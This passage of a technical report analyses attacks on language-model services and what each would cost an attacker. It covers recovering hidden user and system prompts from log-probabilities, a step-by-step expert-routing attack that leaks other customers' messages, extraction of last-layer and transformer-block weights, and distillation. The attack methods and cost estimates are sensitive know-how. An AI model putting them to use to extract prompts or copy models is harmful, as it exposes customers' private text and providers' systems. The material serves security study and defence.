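| Llama 2 Chat, text only | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat, compressed scores, 16 steps | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| Llama 2 Chat, compressed scores, 32 steps | 45.4% | 56.7% | 9.9% |
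| Llama 2 Chat, compressed scores, 64 steps | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, compressed scores, 32 steps | 32.6% | 21.6% | 5.1% |

The paper's headline result is the rise from 17% to 60% on coding requests. The baseline is an earlier method that used only text, so the gain comes both from seeing scores and from seeing them for many steps.

The single-step rows isolate the effect of compression. On coding requests, compression changed the recovery rate from 2.5% to 3.2%, which is within the margin of error. It did better on similar prompts, possibly because the compressed form is easier for the inverter to use. For the base version of Llama 2, which hasn't had chat training, the two methods had nearly the same recovery rate, about 27%. Compression adds no information about the prompt, and nearly all the gain comes from reading more of the reply.

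However, the comparison doesn't give both methods the same number of logprobs. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of only 32,000, so 64 steps of compressed scores take about eight times as many logprobs as one full output. The logprobs needed for one full output would cover only seven steps.

Nazir and colleagues attribute the weaker results on Llama 3 to its more thorough safety and instruction training. They also trained its inverter for half as many passes through the data, which may explain part of the gap.

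System prompts were much harder to recover. On two collections, the recovered text's token overlap with the original was 38% and 34%, measured by F1 score, which penalises both missing and extra tokens. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51% and 44%. This much overlap could reveal what a system prompt is about, but not its exact wording.

### What an attack on a closed model would cost

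An inverter works best on the model it was trained for. When Nazir and colleagues applied one trained on Llama 2 7B Chat to Mistral 7B, its token overlap was 38% on prompts similar to the training data, compared with 61% for the text-only method. An attacker would probably have to collect new training data from the closed model they were targeting.

At $5 per million calls, collecting 16 steps of compressed scores for 2 million prompts from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $150,000, compared with about $3.2 million for full outputs. Both figures are probably too low, because long prompts cost more per call, but they show that compression saves the most money when collecting training data for the inverter. Once the inverter is trained, reading 16 steps for one hidden prompt would cost about 8 cents.

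An attacker who doesn't know the width can collect more scores than necessary. Collecting 8,192 scores per step for a model whose width is 4,096 doubles the bill, but this is still a twelfth of the cost of full outputs. Nazir and colleagues collected 100 more scores than the width, for randomly chosen tokens, because some tokens' scores add almost no information to the others. In the toy model, *cat* and *rug* would be a bad pair, since one score is always twice the other.

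A careful attacker wouldn't pay double for the whole training set. They could first measure the width, either for a few hundred dollars with the method of Carlini and colleagues or from the first few thousand outputs of the training set. Knowing the width in advance would therefore save at most a few hundred dollars on a project costing at least $150,000. The large saving is possible because a transformer's scores have far fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens, which is public knowledge.

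It takes d scores, where d is the model's width, to fix the whole output, but an attacker who has the model's weights may be able to identify a short prompt from fewer. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, searched for the prompts that would reproduce given outputs from TinyStories-33M, a small model with a width of 768 and a vocabulary of 50,257. The prompts were one to three random tokens long. The search found 99.9% of them with all the scores for one output token, 92% with only the top 100 scores, and 86% with the top five scores for each of 25 output tokens.

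Even with all the scores and a longer search, this method's success rate fell from 100% for three-token prompts to 14% for ten-token prompts, and system prompts are often far longer. But it needs no training data, which is another reason discovering that a service runs an open-weight model is more useful to an attacker than learning the model's width.

### When the API returns less

Nazir and colleagues' method needs logprobs for the same tokens at every step, so the attacker has to use logit bias to make the API return them. They acknowledge that removing logit bias blocks the attack. GPT-6 Astra returns no logprobs.

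If a provider hides logprobs but keeps logit bias, an attacker can use the slower method of Carlini and colleagues, which takes 3.7 queries per score. At the same price per call, reading 16 steps for one prompt would cost about $1.40, and collecting the training data would cost nearly $3 million. Few attackers would spend that much unless the prompts were very valuable.

Text-only methods work with any API. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read a reply backwards and continue into the prompt that produced it. They report 65% exact recovery for Qwen3-0.6B Chat, a very small model, and 17% for Llama 2 7B Chat. These figures are doubtful because the reported average token overlap is lower, at 64% and 12%. An exactly recovered prompt has 100% overlap, so the average overlap should be at least as high as the exact recovery rate. When they tried the Qwen inverter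 on replies from GPT-4o, exact recovery dropped sharply, but the recovered prompts were often close in meaning.

The number of replies also matters. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) distinguishes an attacker who intercepts a single reply to someone else's prompt from a customer who wants the system prompt and can keep asking questions. The customer can also ask the model to repeat its instructions. On coding prompts, the best such request recovered none from the chat version of Llama 2 but 62% from the base version, more than the 48% that Nazir and colleagues' inverter recovered with 32 steps.

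### Prompt leakage through expert routing

Some attacks depend on a model's design rather than its dimensions. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) studies expert-choice routing, in which each expert chooses tokens from a batch that may contain several customers' text. Each expert can process only a fixed number of tokens, and a token that no expert chooses skips the experts in that layer. One customer's text can therefore affect how the model processes another's.

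The attack recovers another customer's message one token at a time:

1. The attacker guesses the next token and submits a message consisting of the part already recovered plus the guess.
2. The attacker adds filler text that takes all but one of the places at a particular expert.
3. If the guess is right, the attacker's token and the victim's are identical and tie for the last place. Their order in the batch decides which one gets it.
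4. The attacker submits the batch again with the order reversed, and checks whether the expert has processed the guessed token in one case but not the other.

Yona and colleagues recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages with about 100 queries to the target per token. The messages were common English words of up to 11 letters, with each letter as one token. The target was the first two layers of Mixtral, an open-weight model. The researchers had replaced its router with an expert-choice one and rounded its numbers to make ties more likely.

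They also assumed that the attacker has a copy of the weights, controls the order of the batch, and can repeatedly make the service process the victim's message alongside the attacker's. An ordinary API customer can do none of this with a closed model. The attacker also uses the copy to work out which experts processed each token. Two layers of eight experts allow 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations, and ten layers would allow 2⁸⁰. Yona and colleagues call the attack currently infeasible against real systems, though they expect others to improve it and think a version without the weights is possible.

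Many deployed models also use a different kind of routing. In gpt-oss and DeepSeek's models, the router chooses experts for each token, so tokens don't compete for places in the way this attack requires. Google describes Gemini 3 Pro as a sparse mixture of experts, which doesn't reveal which kind of routing it uses. An attacker would need to know the routing type and couldn't infer it from the width or depth. A provider that uses expert-choice routing can protect its customers by keeping different customers' tokens from competing, or by adding randomness to the batch order or the routing.

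Ordinary routing can leak prompts too, but only to someone who can observe the hardware. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker runs a program on the same processor as the model or can read a graphics chip's performance counters. The researchers used traces of expert activity to infer private details in healthcare prompts with 99.8% success and to reconstruct 92.8% of the model's responses.

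Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, assumed an attacker already had a complete record of the experts chosen and tested how much the attacker could learn from it. The smaller gpt-oss model uses 4 of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers, and these choices can carry up to 363 bits of information per token. Identifying one token in its vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits. Their decoder, trained on 100 million tokens, recovered 91% of the tokens in 32-token passages. API customers never see the expert choices, but when a service spreads a model across machines with different owners, any of those owners could record some or all of them.

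## Copying the model's weights or behaviour

Someone can copy a closed model by recovering its weights, or an equivalent set that gives the same output for every input, or by training a different model to give similar answers. An exact copy needs the original's architecture, which a leaked width and depth would partly reveal. Training an imitation doesn't require this information, because the imitation can have any architecture.

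### How little the last layer contains

The last-layer matrix is the only part of a commercial language model that researchers have extracted through an API. In Llama 3 8B, this matrix has 128,256 × 4,096 entries, or about 525 million of the model's 8.03 billion parameters. In larger models its share is usually smaller, because the vocabulary grows much more slowly than the layers.

| Model | Last-layer matrix | Total parameters | Share |
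|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 51 million | 353 million | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 525 million | 8.03 billion | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.1 billion | 405 billion | 0.5% |
| Larger gpt-oss model | 579 million | 116.83 billion | 0.5% |

The method relies on the last step being a plain matrix multiplication. The layers underneath contain nonlinear steps, which don't preserve sums. The simplest, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying ReLU to 1 and −1 and then adding the results gives 1, but adding the numbers first and then applying ReLU gives 0. Carlini and colleagues explain in their post for general readers that "even a single non-linearity would break the attack".

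The attacker also never sees the final vectors. Extraction gives W · G, where W is the last-layer matrix and G is unknown, so the attacker can calculate only a version of each final vector scrambled by G. The scrambling mixes the vector's entries together, while functions like ReLU act on each entry separately.

Carlini and colleagues suggest one way to narrow down G. Providers often store weights in only 4 or 8 bits, so each weight has few possible values. Only one of the infinitely many matrices W · G should consist entirely of allowed values. Finding it is NP-hard in general, meaning nobody knows an efficient method that always works, although some cases may be easier. This matrix would be a nearly bit-for-bit copy of W, but it would reveal nothing from the layers below.

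The last layer is far more useful to an attacker if everything beneath it is already public. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2021 attack by Zanella-Béguelin and others on models that combine a public pretrained network with a private final layer. An attacker can calculate the final vectors of such a model, so the last layer is the only part they lack. This would apply to a company that adapts an open-weight model by retraining only its last layer.

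### Recovering small ReLU networks

Researchers have recovered complete networks from queries, but only small ones. Most of this work concerns networks of ReLU neurons. For example, one such neuron might compute max(0, 2x + 3y − 6). With y at 0, its output stays at 0 until x reaches 3, then rises by 2 for each unit of x. With x at 0, the output stays at 0 until y reaches 2, then rises by 3 for each unit of y. An attacker who finds the two points where the output starts to rise, and measures the slopes, can work out all three numbers in the neuron.

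In a larger network, later layers rescale each neuron's output, so the slopes give the neuron's weights only up to a common factor. The attacker must also work out on which side of the kink the neuron is active. This is hard because max(0, z) and max(0, −z) differ only by z, a straight line, so they bend by the same amount at z = 0. Once the attacker has solved both problems for the first layer, they can calculate its outputs and start on the second.

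Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov introduced this layer-by-layer attack in 2020. They recovered a network with one hidden layer and about 100,000 parameters using roughly 3 million queries, but their method for finding the weights' signs took exponentially longer as layers got wider. In 2024 Canales-Martínez and others found a much faster method and tested it on a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters, but they assumed that the attacker had already recovered the weights apart from their signs.

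Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, recovered both the weights and the signs and found that the weights were now the bottleneck, not the signs. They extracted a network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes. On a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each, they failed to recover the fourth layer after 36 hours.

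Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) were the first to fully extract an eight-layer network, in *Navigating the Deep*. They found that the earlier attack often had too few measurements to determine the weights it was solving for, and that it misidentified neurons in deeper layers as part of the layer under attack. After fixing both problems, they recovered two image classifiers, each with eight hidden layers of eight neurons. The larger one took about 930 million queries and 19.5 hours. When they doubled the neurons per layer to 16, the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

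Liu and colleagues report recovering 99.9% of the weights that mattered in the larger classifier, but this figure mostly reflects the first layer, which is the easiest to attack. That layer connects the 3,072 input values to the first eight neurons and holds about 98% of the network's weights. In the later hidden layers, they recovered between 90% and 95% of the weights that mattered. Since one missing weight can affect many inputs, the copy had every weight it needed for only 73% of the input space.

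These attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any real numbers as input, and sees the raw output, which the network computes with 64-bit arithmetic. Researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. According to the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025), newer attacks need only the label a classifier chooses, such as "dog" or "car". In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) extended extraction to networks with activation functions other than ReLU and concluded that keeping these functions secret doesn't protect a network.

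In principle, an attacker might not need to know the architecture. According to Liu and colleagues, Fefferman proved in 1994 that the outputs of one kind of network, built from smooth S-shaped functions, determine both its architecture and its weights. But the proof assumes perfect knowledge of the outputs, which no real attacker has.

### Attacks on transformer parts in 2026

In 2024 there was no comparable attack on the inside of a transformer. Several appeared in 2026, starting with attacks on attention alone. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (*Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, 2026) studied single-head attention in a simplified setting and saw no immediate implications for real models. Wang, Lei and colleagues (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models*, 2026) recovered a six-head attention layer almost exactly, but its width was only 8.

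In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) attacked the small neural network that follows attention in each layer, using small image-classifying transformers. They used 8,193 queries to measure how the network's output curves as the input changes, and closely recovered most of the directions in its first matrix. After fitting the remaining weights, they put their copy into the original classifier, which then gave the same answer as before more than 92% of the time.

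Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, worked on networks taken from the language models Qwen, Llama and Gemma. For Llama, they recovered the directions of all 8,192 rows of the gate matrix, though they used only 256 of the network's input coordinates. When the target ran at the numerical precisions models normally use, the copies' outputs had a median error of between 0.3% and 4.6%, and no copy reproduced every stored weight.

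The most complete result is from December 2026. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered a whole layer, or block, including attention, the small network and the steps that rescale vectors. Their largest block had a width of 256 and just over a million parameters, and took about 268,000 queries to recover at most precisions. The copy's outputs were within 1% of the original's, even when the original used 16-bit arithmetic. All 72 test runs succeeded, but the blocks had random rather than trained weights and did not encode token order.

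Zheng and colleagues also describe a November 2026 method by Lin and others that handles several layers at once. It works on small synthetic models, needs 128-bit arithmetic, and requires the final vector at every position in the text.

In 2024 Carlini and colleagues listed five reasons why existing attacks could not scale to production language models, and newer work has already weakened most of them.

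| Obstacle in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Language models accept tokens, not arbitrary numbers | Unsolved: the attack on a full block still feeds in vectors of the attacker's choice |
| They use smoother functions than ReLU | Attacks now work on the two most common ones, GELU and SiLU |
| They contain attention, rescaling steps and shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output | Zheng and colleagues handle all of these in one block |
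| They are far larger than any network yet extracted | The largest full block has about a million parameters; one in Llama 3 8B has about 218 million |
| They return outputs with limited precision | Attacks tolerate 16-bit arithmetic if they can see the block's whole output vector |

The restriction to tokens is a serious obstacle because these attacks measure how the output changes when the input changes by a tiny amount. A customer can send *cat* or *dog*, but not a vector a thousandth of the way from one to the other. The customer also sees only the final output, after every layer has acted.

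The number of queries may be a smaller problem. If the schedule that Zheng and colleagues used also worked for a block with the dimensions of one in Llama 3 8B, it would take about 11 million queries, roughly a thousandth of what NightVision needs to estimate a width. But Llama's blocks also share keys and values between heads and encode token order, two features that Zheng and colleagues leave to future work.

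### Why a leaked architecture isn't enough

Zheng and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the block's width, the number of heads, the inner size of the small network and the function it uses. Hasan and Vassilev also take the dimensions as known and leave inferring them outside the scope of their study. A leaked width would therefore give an attacker only one of the details these papers assume. The attacker could probably guess some of the others from published designs, though Shi and Fu didn't test what happens when a guess is wrong.

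Knowing a closed model's width and depth currently adds almost nothing to an outsider's ability to copy it exactly. Shi and Fu knew the exact dimensions of the networks they attacked in the open-weight models Qwen, Llama and Gemma, but they still had to send inputs directly into those networks. They write that working out a network's responses from the model's final outputs "remains unsolved". An outsider who knew a closed model's full architecture would face the same problem. Knowing the width and depth would become more useful if someone solved it.

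The stolen last layer might help an attacker more than the width does. The attacker can use it to turn a full set of scores back into the model's final vector, apart from the unknown G. This vector is closer to the output vector that Zheng and colleagues assume. But a transformer rescales its final vector just before the last layer, which removes nearly all information about the vector's original length. The vector also combines the effects of every layer.

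### How distillation works

Distillation avoids these problems because it doesn't try to find the original weights. It trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher's probabilities p are available, training adjusts the student's weights so that its own probabilities q reduce

loss = −Σ p · ln q

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The toy model gave *cat* 24%, *dog* 9% and *mat* 67%. A student that gives them 40%, 10% and 50% has a loss of about 0.89. The lowest possible loss is about 0.83, which the student reaches when its probabilities equal the teacher's.

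If the API returns only text, the copier can collect the teacher's replies and train the student to predict them. The two models then don't need the same vocabulary. Neither procedure uses the teacher's width or depth. DeepSeek, for instance, trained dense Qwen and Llama models on text from its own R1, a much larger mixture-of-experts model.

A student's width limits how exactly it can match a teacher's full set of probabilities. Suppose someone distils the toy model into a student with a width of 1. The student's scores for the three tokens are always the same three numbers, multiplied by a number that depends on the prompt. The toy's scores are (2, 1, 3) for prompt A and (1, 3, 4) for prompt B. Subtracting the average from each set doesn't affect the probabilities and leaves (0, −1, 1) and about (−1.67, 0.33, 1.33). These aren't multiples of each other, so no student of width 1 can match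 the probabilities for both prompts exactly. But a student that uses (0, −1, 1) can still rank *mat* first for both.

A student narrower than a real teacher has the same limitation. This may not matter much for copying replies, since replies depend mostly on the few most likely tokens. A copier who wants to avoid the limitation can choose a wide student without knowing the teacher's exact width.

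### Whether matching the architecture helps

There is little evidence that a matching architecture improves a copy. Foerster and colleagues write that a copier doesn't always need to know the architecture, but that knowing it raises fidelity, meaning how often the copy agrees with the original. They cite Oh and colleagues, whose attack experiment measured how often misleading images made using one classifier also fooled another. This is at best indirect support, because two models can be fooled by the same images without giving the same answers in general.

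Even perfectly matching the architecture would not produce an exact copy. Foerster and colleagues describe an experiment in which the copier had all the original training data and hyperparameters (the settings that control training). The best copy agreed with the original only 93.4% of the time, because training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. An outsider distilling a closed language model has neither the data nor the settings, so uncertainty about the architecture is probably a minor source of error.

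The student's total size matters more than its shape, at least for knowledge. On Li's test of obscure facts, a typical model with 8 billion parameters would score about 39%, less than half GPT-5.5's score. Distilling GPT-5.5 into a model that small probably wouldn't close much of the gap, because stored facts take up weights. Knowing the teacher's total parameter count could help a copier choose a student large enough to match the teacher's recall. But the copier could instead run Li's test on the teacher and pick a student large enough to score about as well.

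### What distillation costs

In 2024 Carlini and colleagues wrote that distilling a model generally wasn't more cost-effective than training one from scratch. That still holds if the new model is trained entirely on text generated by the original. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Generating that many would cost $750 million at GPT-6 Astra's output price, while the computing for the training run would cost about $1.5 million, assuming H100 chips at $3 an hour and 40% of their peak speed.

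A copier can start from an open-weight model that already has general language skills and use the closed model's replies only to improve it. A billion tokens of replies would cost $50,000, plus the cost of the prompts. A small company could afford that, but whether a billion tokens is enough depends on the skill the copier wants to transfer.

This cheaper route also makes the teacher's architecture nearly irrelevant, because the student takes its width and depth from the open-weight model. A copier who learned that the teacher was wider than the student could pick a different starting model, but would have more reason to choose the one that performs best.

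### Whether a stolen last layer adds to the threat

Carlini and colleagues left open whether stealing part of a model is a greater threat than distillation. A stolen last layer might help a distiller in two ways.

The copier could build the stolen matrix into the student. The unknown G wouldn't matter, because training could teach the layers below to produce final vectors that cancel it out. This is a rare case where the student needs the teacher's width, so that the matrix fits. If the teacher were Llama 3 8B, the copier would start with 6.5% of the weights and still have to train the rest. To start from an open-weight model of a different width, they would have to add a layer connecting it to the stolen matrix. Giving up a good starting model instead would probably set the copier back more than the stolen matrix would help.

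The copier could also use the output subspace to collect the teacher's full scores more cheaply. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that, for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, full scores for a billion tokens would cost $100 million without the subspace and $4 million with it. The same number of tokens of plain text costs $50,000, even at GPT-6 Astra's higher prices. The student learns more from a full set of scores than from a single sampled token, but each set would have to be as useful as 80 tokens of text to be worth the money.

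Stealing the last layer therefore adds little to the threat from distillation. It cuts the cost of collecting full scores by a large percentage, but collecting them would still usually cost more than collecting text. The approach also requires logprobs, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't return.
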